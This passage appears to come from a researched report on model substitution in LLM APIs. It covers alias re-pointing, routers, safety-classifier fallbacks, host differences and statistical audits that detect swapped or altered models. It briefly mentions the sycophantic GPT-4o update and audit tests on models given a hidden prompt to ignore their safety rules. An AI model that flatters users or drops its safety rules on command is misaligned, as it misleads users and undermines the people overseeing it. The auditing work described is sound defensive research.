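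The update probably reached only one identifier in the API. OpenAI described it as a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and its documentation from the period identifies `chatgpt-4o-latest` as the name that follows ChatGPT's version. The alias `gpt-4o` pointed to the August 2024 snapshot when the developer asked about it on the forum in November 2025. Unless OpenAI had moved it forward and back in between, programs that used `gpt-4o` or a dated snapshot never received the sycophantic model. The update may not have reached `chatgpt-4o-latest` either, because OpenAI promised to update that name "when there are significant changes", and this change lasted only a few days.

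OpenAI still updates models under existing names. In May 2026, it announced a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant for ChatGPT and the API, this time in its release notes.

### When the tool changes and the model does not

A fixed model identifier does not protect users from changes in the software between them and the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a Claude model reads and edits a developer's files. In March and April 2026, many users complained that the tool's work had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model.

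Anthropic's account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), traced the complaints to three changes in the tool:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. The aim was to shorten long waits. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the tool do this again on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
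- On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt that told the model to be brief. This hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

According to Anthropic, the API was not affected, so developers who called the models directly got the usual behaviour while Claude Code users got worse results from the same weights. The three changes started at different times and affected different groups of users, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Users correctly noticed that the served system had changed, but they mistakenly suspected the model.

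### An early measurement of drift

Users have complained that models have got worse for about as long as ChatGPT has existed, and such complaints are hard to check from memory. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

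Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the programming test had partly measured formatting. The June version put its code between marks that chat windows use to display code, and the test ran the whole answer as a program, so correct code failed. Without the marks, the June version did better than the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that the first draft had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, which produced the figures above.

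The criticism refutes the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but not the claim that it had changed. A customer whose software ran the answers directly would have seen most of them fail after the update, even if the code itself was good. This could have happened without the customer changing anything, because in June 2023 OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-4` from the March version to the June one.

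### Why providers re-point names

Providers have good reasons to move customers to newer models, such as fixing faults. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o, it could restore the old version for all ChatGPT users in about a day. But customers who have pinned a snapshot keep its faults as well as its strengths until they switch.

Providers also replace models because of cost and capacity. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new releases, since each model in service occupies expensive hardware even if few people use it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation to cache earlier text, so DeepSeek can serve more users for less money. Engineers also have to keep old models working as the hardware and the API around them change.

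Customers who had checked the old model have to repeat their checks on the new one. A hospital that had tested a model on 500 questions about drug interactions would have to put them to the new model and have a pharmacist mark the answers, which would take 25 hours at three minutes an answer. OpenAI's six months are ample time for this, and Google's two weeks are probably enough if nothing goes wrong. In an email that lionkor (2026) reposted as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, DeepSeek invited customers to compare V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash and report any problems, but gave them only from a Thursday to the following Monday.

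If marking the answers shows that the new model does badly, the hospital has to rewrite its prompts or find another supplier, and it can compare the two models only while both are running. Researchers who want to repeat an old experiment have the same problem, which Anthropic lists among the downsides of retiring models. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again one day. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its shutdown date.

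## Choosing a model for each request

When a provider re-points an alias, every customer who uses it moves to the new model at about the same time. A provider can also choose a model separately for each request, so two people who send the same question in the same second may get answers from different models.

A router sends each request to one of several systems, based on some property of the request, such as its length, its topic or the account it came from. The front end of a replicated service does much the same job, which makes routing the closest parallel to replication. But replication transparency covers only behaviourally compatible copies, and providers often route requests between deliberately different systems.

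| Reason for the choice | What decides it | What can answer | Should the alternatives behave alike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load | Which servers have room | Copies of one model | Yes |
| Difficulty | How hard the question looks | A fast model or a slower reasoning model | No |
| Safety | Whether a classifier flags the request | The requested model or a less capable one | No |
| Host | Which company the customer or an intermediary picks | One model on different companies' machines | Customers tend to assume so |

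Suppose a router chooses between systems A and B, and sends a share w(x) of the requests with prompt x to B. The probability of each answer y is then a mixture:

`P(y|x) = (1 − w(x)) · P_A(y|x) + w(x) · P_B(y|x)`

If A and B have the same output distribution, w has no effect on it, and customers lose nothing by not knowing how the router works. If their distributions differ, a provider that changes only w changes the distribution of answers customers get, even though both models stay the same.

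### Copies that turned out to be unequal

Providers run many copies of a popular model, and a load balancer sends each request to one with spare capacity. This is ordinary replication as long as the copies are equivalent.

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes several weeks in which the company's copies of Claude were not equal. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and aims for the same quality on all of them. On August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of requests for the model. On August 29, a routine change to the load balancing sent more ordinary requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share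 reached 16%.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This share can be so much higher than 0.8% because programming tools send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% risk, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The risks were not independent, however, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. Some customers therefore got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

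The other two faults were on the servers themselves. A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a compiler bug could make the system skip the most probable next token.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging may also have hidden them. By the mixture formula, if 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, the average score over all requests can fall by at most 0.8 points, even if those requests all fail. Suppose that the good servers pass 90% of a test and the faulty ones 80%. In the worst hour, the average would have been 88.4%, a drop that is easy to mistake for noise, while a customer stuck on a faulty server would have seen a ten-point drop.

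These customers would have needed to know which group of servers had answered. Naming the model in the reply would not have helped, because they had asked for Sonnet 4 and were getting it. An odd symptom is also not enough to identify its cause. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes answers that switched language mid-sentence, in one case to Korean, which looks much like Anthropic's stray characters. The cause there was an implementation bug that produced token sequences unfamiliar to the model, and it affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

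### GPT-5's router

OpenAI made routing part of the product with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its launch announcement and system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) describe a fast model that answers most questions, a slower one that reasons before answering, and a router that picks between them in real time. The system card calls the models `gpt-5-main` and `gpt-5-thinking`. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needs tools such as web search, and what the user has asked for. Someone who writes "think hard about this" is more likely to get the reasoning model. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models handle their requests.

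OpenAI kept training the router on data from ChatGPT use, including when people switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how often the answers were correct, so w(x) was meant to change over time. This applied to ChatGPT, but developers using the API could call the reasoning model directly, so a program that named it did not depend on the router.

The two models are not compatible under any criterion that includes the quality of answers to hard questions, because otherwise there would be no reason to run the slower one. Routing can still work well if the router is good at recognising hard questions. If the fast model gets 60% of hard questions right and the reasoning model 90%, a router that recognises four hard questions in five gives users 84%, and most easy questions still get a quick reply. If the router stops working and everything goes to the fast model, accuracy on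 hard questions falls to 60%.

Something like this happened when GPT-5 launched. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the automatic switch had been broken for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Users who knew only that they had chosen "GPT-5" could not have known whether the router was broken or the model was bad.

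This was not model substitution by the definition used here, because OpenAI had told users that "GPT-5" in ChatGPT meant a group of models with a router in front. A name can honestly refer to such a system, but users then learn less from it, and anyone who wants to repeat a result needs a record of which model produced it. There is a stronger case for calling it substitution when the router responds to something users were not told about, as with ChatGPT's later routing of emotional conversations.

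### A flagged request to Claude Fable 5

A safety fallback works only if the fallback model behaves differently from the model it replaces. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology too dangerous to offer to everyone. It used classifiers to flag risky requests and had Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, answer them instead. This would have given no protection if Opus 4.8 had been behaviourally compatible with Fable 5 on those requests. A safety fallback therefore cannot qualify as replication transparency, and the important question for the user is whether the provider identifies the model that answered.

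*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how the API handles flagged requests. Suppose a software company's program sends `claude-fable-5` a question about a security flaw. Automated checks run on every request, and the cybersecurity classifier flags this one. The response then depends on whether the company has permitted a fallback.

If it hasn't, the API returns a refusal. The reply has status code 200, which means success, so a program that checks only for errors will not notice the refusal. The `stop_reason` field records the refusal, and `stop_details` can give its category: `cyber`, `bio`, or `reasoning_extraction` (for attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking). The category lets the company distinguish a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself, though `stop_details` is sometimes empty.

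To permit a fallback, the company adds a `fallbacks` entry that names Opus 4.8. The API then passes the blocked request to Opus and returns its answer. The reply records the change in three places:

- The `model` field contains `claude-opus-4-8`, the model that finally answered.
- A block of type `fallback` marks the point in the text where one model took over from the other.
- A usage record, `usage.iterations`, lists each attempt with its model and number of tokens.

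Only the usage record reliably shows which models wrote an answer in every case. After a fallback, later turns of the conversation can go straight to Opus, and these turns have no `fallback` block because no switch happens partway through. When an answer is streamed, there is also no visible switch if the classifier blocks Fable before the first words. If the classifier steps in partway through the answer, the program keeps Fable's text and Opus continues from there, but the `model` field lists only Opus.

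Each request has to include the permission, since it can't be set for a whole account. In a program that runs several agents (copies of the model working on different parts of a job), only the agent whose request was refused moves to Opus, and the others stay on Fable. Bricken and colleagues also warn companies not to base usage statistics on the model they requested, because those figures are wrong whenever a fallback has answered.

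If Opus is overloaded, the API returns the refusal with the name of a model to try. API customers can therefore choose between a weaker answer and no answer, and find out afterwards which model they got. Users of Anthropic's own apps don't choose in advance, but Anthropic said it would tell them whenever a fallback occurred. In this respect the fallback differs from the concealed limits Anthropic also placed on Fable 5.

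According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure is an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to the rate in any one profession. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus, so a biologist might have seen a fallback in nearly every session while a novelist saw none. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests.

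Anthropic also reported that its classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. The test blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't cover the help Opus would be able and willing to give after a fallback.

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolbook biology now mostly stay with Fable, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

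By then the second model had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A person who asked Fable the same biology question in June and in late August could have received the first answer from Opus 4.8 and the second from Fable or Opus 5, both under the name Fable 5. This was a large change to the served system for anyone working in biology, but not a silent update, because Anthropic published what it changed and when.

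### GPT-5.3-Codex before the notices

Four months before Fable 5, OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, a level at which a model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests. Earlier models had failed at least one.

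According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, again a weaker model.

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 were close on some tests and far apart on others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports scores of 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. GPT-5.3-Codex led by 77.3% to 62.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work with typed commands, and by 64.7% to 37.9% on a test of operating a desktop computer. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug might not have noticed the switch, but one using the model to run a long series of commands could well have.

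OpenAI's launch announcement, as it now stands, says that some requests may go to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), also dated February 5, warns security professionals only that the safeguards may affect them. Neither tells a user that a particular answer came from another model. Users needed a notice in the product for that, and the Codex documentation shows that rerouting began before most of them had one. At the time of writing, only the latest test version of the command-line tool displayed a message, and OpenAI expected to add it to its other programs "in the next few days".

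In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a programmer described a session with GPT-5.3-Codex that suddenly became slower and felt different. The programmer learned of the switch from the log for February 12, which listed `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` as the responding model. This is a single report, and the log does not record why the switch happened. The report fits OpenAI's statement that request logs would show the responding model, but few people read logs while they work.

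OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers could flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion" of traffic, but its documentation gives no count of such mistakes. The checks applied largely to whole accounts, and OpenAI planned to move most of them to individual requests. Until then, a flagged user could apparently lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated tasks as well. Users could report errors or regain access by verifying their identity, but only if they noticed they had lost it.

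Version 0.102.0 of the Codex command-line tool later added a warning for downgrades after a safety check. In the same version, OpenAI introduced a `model/rerouted` notification, which lets any program built on Codex detect a model switch and display it.

For users who received no notice, this was model substitution, because they had selected one model and another answered. OpenAI decided within days or weeks that users should know, and Anthropic built the notice in from the start. One argument against a notice is that malicious users also learn from it that the safeguards have reacted.

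OpenAI has since moved away from automatic switching. With GPT-5.6, a user whose request needs more checking sees a message and can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI calls the switch optional and promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". For the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes `cyber_policy` errors and temporary loss of access, but no switch to another model.

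According to the same documentation, the model behind an alias can change for customers approved for cybersecurity work, and it depends on each customer's access. Two approved companies could therefore send identical requests to the same alias on the same day and reach different models, which matters to anyone comparing results.

### One name, several hosts

Customers can often buy the same model from several companies. Anyone with suitable hardware can serve an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), and large cloud companies serve many closed models under agreements with their developers. The hosts use the same model name, but each runs its own served system.

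One difference is the numerical precision of the weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes if each weight is a 16-bit number, 70 gigabytes at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a host that rounds the weights to 8 bits can fit the model on one chip instead of two and charge less. This rounding, called quantisation, changes the weights, unlike the batching effects described earlier.

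A host might call the 8-bit version compatible because its average test scores are the same, even though its output distribution differs. The model's name usually doesn't reveal the precision. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, lets customers restrict requests to hosts that use certain precisions, but customers have to know the setting exists and why it matters.

Hosts also add their own content filters. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud describes filters that screen both prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, a prompt that the filter catches produces an error, and an answer that it catches stops early, with `content_filter` as the stated reason. In both cases, the customer can see that a filter intervened. But a nurse's question about self-harm might still get an answer from OpenAI's own API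 and an error from Azure, even though both use the same weights.

The Fable 5 fallback varies in the same way. At launch, the API could switch to Opus automatically on Anthropic's own service and on its Claude Platform on AWS. According to Bricken and colleagues, this did not work on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, where customers had to build the fallback into their own programs. Customers who did not build it received refusals to questions that Opus would have answered on the first two services.

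Retirement dates also differ between hosts, as they did for Claude 3 Haiku. *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the dates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 family. OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from its Codex web service on June 2, and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot was to drop it on June 5. In the API, `gpt-5.2-codex` was due to last until July 23 and `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` until August 10. A team that used the model through Copilot but tested it through the API could have kept testing it for weeks after its programmers had moved to another model.

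A host can also redirect requests when its supplier fails. On July 20, 2026, the provider behind GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot returned intermittent errors for part of the day. GitHub (2026) told users that it was automatically rerouting traffic to reduce the impact, and suggested that they choose another model to avoid disruption. GitHub could have been sending requests to other servers running GPT-5.3-Codex, which is ordinary replication, or to a different model, which is a fallback. A programmer could have told which only if each reply named the model that produced it.

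## Detecting a substitution from outside

Customers who do not know which model answered, or do not trust the name in the reply, can only study the answers. One answer is rarely enough to identify the model, since a model can phrase the same answer in many ways and two models can phrase it alike. An auditor therefore collects many answers and tests whether they could plausibly have come from the expected model.

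### The auditor's problem

The auditor needs two samples, one from a trusted reference with distribution P(y|x) and one from the API under test with distribution Q(y|x). The reference can be a copy of an open-weight model on the auditor's own machine, which shows whether a host serves the model as published. It can also be a set of answers that the same API gave last month, which shows whether the service has changed. In both cases the auditor tests whether P and Q are equal on the chosen prompts, because most servers cannot reproduce outputs bit for bit.

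An auditor can wrongly flag an unchanged service or miss a real change. Auditors usually fix the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then ask how often the test detects a real change, which is called its power. A test with 5% false alarms and 5% power is worthless, since it flags changed and unchanged services equally often.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that simpler checks do badly. When asked to identify themselves, models usually named their family and developer but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Storing the weights in fewer bits barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Text classifiers trained to tell original models from 8-bit versions were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although the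 same kind of classifier had been right about 98% of the time on unrelated models. Comparing answers word for word at temperature zero was too strict a test. Across 100 prompts, no commercial service's output exactly matched that of a local copy.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a comparison of two samples and measure the distance between them with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To compute it, the auditor first needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues mainly use a simple one. If two answers respond to different prompts, the score is zero. Otherwise it is the number of positions at which both answers have the same token. The distance is then

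`MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 · E[k(p, q)]`

where E means the average, p and p′ are two independent draws from the reference, and q and q′ are two from the API. The first two terms measure how much the answers from one source resemble each other, and the last measures how much they resemble answers from the other source. If the sources have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

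Suppose the reference answers a single prompt with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the API answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two API answers with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

Real samples vary by chance, so their estimated distance is hardly ever exactly zero. The auditor has to find out how large it gets when nothing is wrong:

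1. Draw about ten answers per prompt from each source, with the same settings.
2. Average the similarity scores within and between the samples, and compute the MMD.
3. Pool all the answers, shuffle them into two new groups, and compute the MMD again. Repeat this perhaps a thousand times.
4. Count how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, conclude that the sources differ.

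The kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one source outputs "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half, while another outputs "red van" and "blue car" equally often. Each word appears in each position as often in one source as in the other, so the MMD is zero. A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect the difference, but an auditor would need far more samples because long answers are almost never identical.

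Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against models with reduced precision or watermarked output in simulations using 25 Wikipedia prompts, ten answers per prompt and 50 tokens per answer. Commercial APIs often return plain text instead of separate tokens, which makes the comparison harder. When the test compared characters, it detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time, but it detected an 8-bit version in only 7% of trials, close to its false-alarm rate. It detected swaps between unrelated models every time and swaps within the Llama family about three-quarters of the time.

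Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine hosts in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models, and passed if its answers matched those from Meta's published weights at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses, and no provider saw the results before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

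Some of the differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. This does not show that Perplexity was running a different model. Its answers were less varied than the reference answers, which a different sampling setting could also have caused.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Model equality testing needs several answers to each prompt, but ordinary customers rarely repeat a prompt that often. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt to the API only once and samples repeatedly from the auditor's own copy of the model.

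For each of 100 prompts from real conversations, the auditor gets one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy. The local copy then scores all 101 answers by how expected their tokens are. At each position, it ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely and records the rank of the token the answer used. An answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks.

If the API serves the same model, its answer is just another member of the group and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over 100 prompts, the API's answers should therefore spread evenly from the most expected to the most surprising. Zhu and colleagues measure any departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

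`ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²`

Here n is the number of prompts, and r(i) is the i-th smallest of the API's relative places, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum is zero when the places are perfectly evenly spaced, and the statistic grows when too many answers bunch at one end.

Zhu and colleagues report the test's power averaged over all possible shares of diverted traffic, from none to all. It was 0.86 to 0.90 for models given a hidden system prompt to ignore their safety rules, and 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions. For 8-bit versions it was only 0.05 to 0.13, so this test mostly misses them too. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

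The rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at the commercial host Nebius and 99% at Novita, another commercial host. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model themselves on another type of GPU, the test flagged it in only 9%. The MMD test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. The service had been leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so almost nothing lined up with the reference. With the space restored, the MMD test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

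An audit takes only 100 API calls, but it also requires 10,000 answers generated locally, so the auditor needs the model's weights and a machine that can run them. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can use this method on GPT or Claude.

### Watching a service for changes

An auditor can detect a change in a service without access to the model's weights by comparing the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Because a change can come at any hour, the auditor has to check often, and the cost of the queries adds up. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that costs almost nothing, in which the auditor sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with its log-probabilities.

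A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token, and some APIs return it for the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests because of batching and differences in hardware. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over a group of requests before a given moment and a group after it, and then averages the absolute differences:

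`S = (1/m) · Σ |a(i) − b(i)|`

The sum runs over the m tokens seen, and a(i) and b(i) are token i's averages before and after. Again, shuffling the requests between the two groups shows how large S gets by chance. Most updates alter nearly all the weights and so slightly shift the reply to any prompt, even one as unrelated to the change as the letter "x".

In laboratory tests on small models, this method detected a single step of fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation and changes the weights much less. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

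The method works only if the provider returns log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter did. A provider can also unintentionally make the checks more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests.

Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. They counted only large shifts, at least twelve standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the published weights do not change. But the method cannot distinguish new weights from a new GPU or a software upgrade. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only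 the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Of four hosts asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

Most APIs return only text, without log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, presents a method that doesn't need them, called border-input tracking, or B3IT. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first word of the answer. Near-ties make identical weights give different answers on a busy server, and B3IT uses them to detect changes in the model.

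If two tokens lead all the others, and the model's raw score for the first exceeds its score for the second by d, then at temperature T

`P(first token) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))`

When two tokens tie, the difference d between their logits is zero, and each appears half the time at any temperature. If an update raises d to 0.05, the first token's share rises to only 51% at the usual temperature of 1, and detecting the change would take thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update raises the share to 99.3%.

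To find border inputs, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Exact arithmetic would produce almost no ties, but rounding and batching produce many. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The auditor then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference and later sends each of the five three times per check. If a provider switched to batch-invariant software, this search would presumably find no border inputs, but any changed answer at temperature zero would then be informative by itself.

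B3IT was about as accurate as the best text-only alternative, but hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices cost $2.20 a year instead of $67. It fails when the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor cannot see the first token. Like log-probability tracking, it also reacts to changes in hardware and software.

In a trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, B3IT found eight lasting changes. One of them was a real substitution but not a silent one, because the host, Together AI, had announced it in its public changelog. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected the name of Mistral's 7B model to a newer 14B model.

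### Which differences are honest?

Two hosts can both run the weights they advertise and still produce measurably different text, because one may use a lower temperature, discourage repeated words or add a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether any of a list of acceptable settings could have produced a service's answers, instead of comparing the service with one reference.

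Their method scores each answer by how surprising it is to the claimed model. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high value. For an answer as a whole,

`z = Σ (s(t) − H(t)) / √(Σ σ²(t))`

where s(t) is the surprisal of the token at position t, H(t) is the average surprisal the model itself would produce there, and σ²(t) is its variance. Typical answers score near zero.

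The audit then adjusts for the host's settings. If a host runs the model at a low temperature, all its answers look a little too predictable, so the audit finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores balance around zero. Answers from another model still stand out after this correction. The audit counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds the highest that the claimed model produces under any of 16 to 19 acceptable settings. In the tests, this limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

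An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. Across 26 ordinary endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When Mei and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with those of another model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations. Unrelated models were the easiest to detect, and the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, was the hardest. When Qwen3.6-27B's answers came from the developer's own platform at full length, the audit almost never detected them, even when they made up a quarter of the total. A provider that kept serving the previous release without saying so might therefore go undetected.

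Mei and colleagues also adapted the MMD and rank tests to allow for the same list of acceptable settings. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a 10% substitution in short answers. Mei and colleagues developed a competing method, but there is a plausible reason for the result, which is that small differences no longer stand out once a test has to tolerate every honest setting.

The list of acceptable settings serves the same purpose as the criteria in the ISO/IEC definition of behavioural compatibility, and someone has to draw up both. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that discourage repetition, false alarms on the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%, because that endpoint apparently uses one. Another host openly adds its own system prompt, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones. That host used the advertised weights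 but served a different system, so whether these are false alarms depends on what the customer thinks the model's name covers.

*AgentProv* (2026) deals with system prompts differently. It checks which tools a model chooses to call, such as a web search or a calculator, because the provider's instructions seem to affect this choice less than they affect the wording of an answer. When providers added system prompts to an unchanged model, this method raised a false alarm in 7% of cases, compared with 53% for the rank test and 67% for model equality testing.

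| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported cost | What it catches | Honest changes that can set it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model equality testing | Several answers per prompt, and a reference sample | Under $1 per audit | Other models, 4-bit versions | A missing space, an added system prompt |
| Rank test | One answer per prompt, and the model's weights | 100 API calls and 10,000 local answers | Hidden system prompts, fine-tuning, 4-bit versions | An added system prompt |
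| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Very small changes in the weights | New hardware or software |
| B3IT | The first token of the answer, at low temperature | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Small changes in the weights | New hardware or software |
| API-TAIL | One answer per prompt, and the model's weights | Under $0.16 and a few GPU minutes | Most other models, from about 10% of traffic | An added system prompt, settings missing from the list |

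### When a provider diverts only some requests

Suppose a provider diverts a fraction e of its traffic to another model. As with any router, the auditor then samples from the mixture `(1 − e) · P + e · Q`, where P is now the advertised model's distribution and Q is the substitute's.

If diversions are independent, each query avoids the substitute with probability 1 − e, and all n queries avoid it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance that at least one query hits a diversion is therefore

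`1 − (1 − e)ⁿ`

| Share of traffic diverted | Queries for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 |

If three requests in 10,000 are diverted (e = 0.0003), an auditor needs about 10,000 queries. An audit of 200 requests would have only a 6% chance of containing a diverted answer.

The calculation assumes that the auditor's queries are representative of the provider's traffic, but most diversions depend on something in the request. Suppose that a provider diverts 60% of questions about one narrow topic, and that this topic makes up 0.05% of its traffic. The diverted share of all traffic is again 0.0003, so an auditor who samples general traffic will rarely hit a diversion. An auditor who asks only about that topic has a 97% chance of hitting one within four queries.

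Targeted questions work only if the auditor can guess what triggers the diversion. If the trigger is the customer's account rather than the topic, no choice of question will help. Repeated queries may also not be independent samples. Under sticky routing like Anthropic's in 2025, one account could send 10,000 queries without reaching the other servers.

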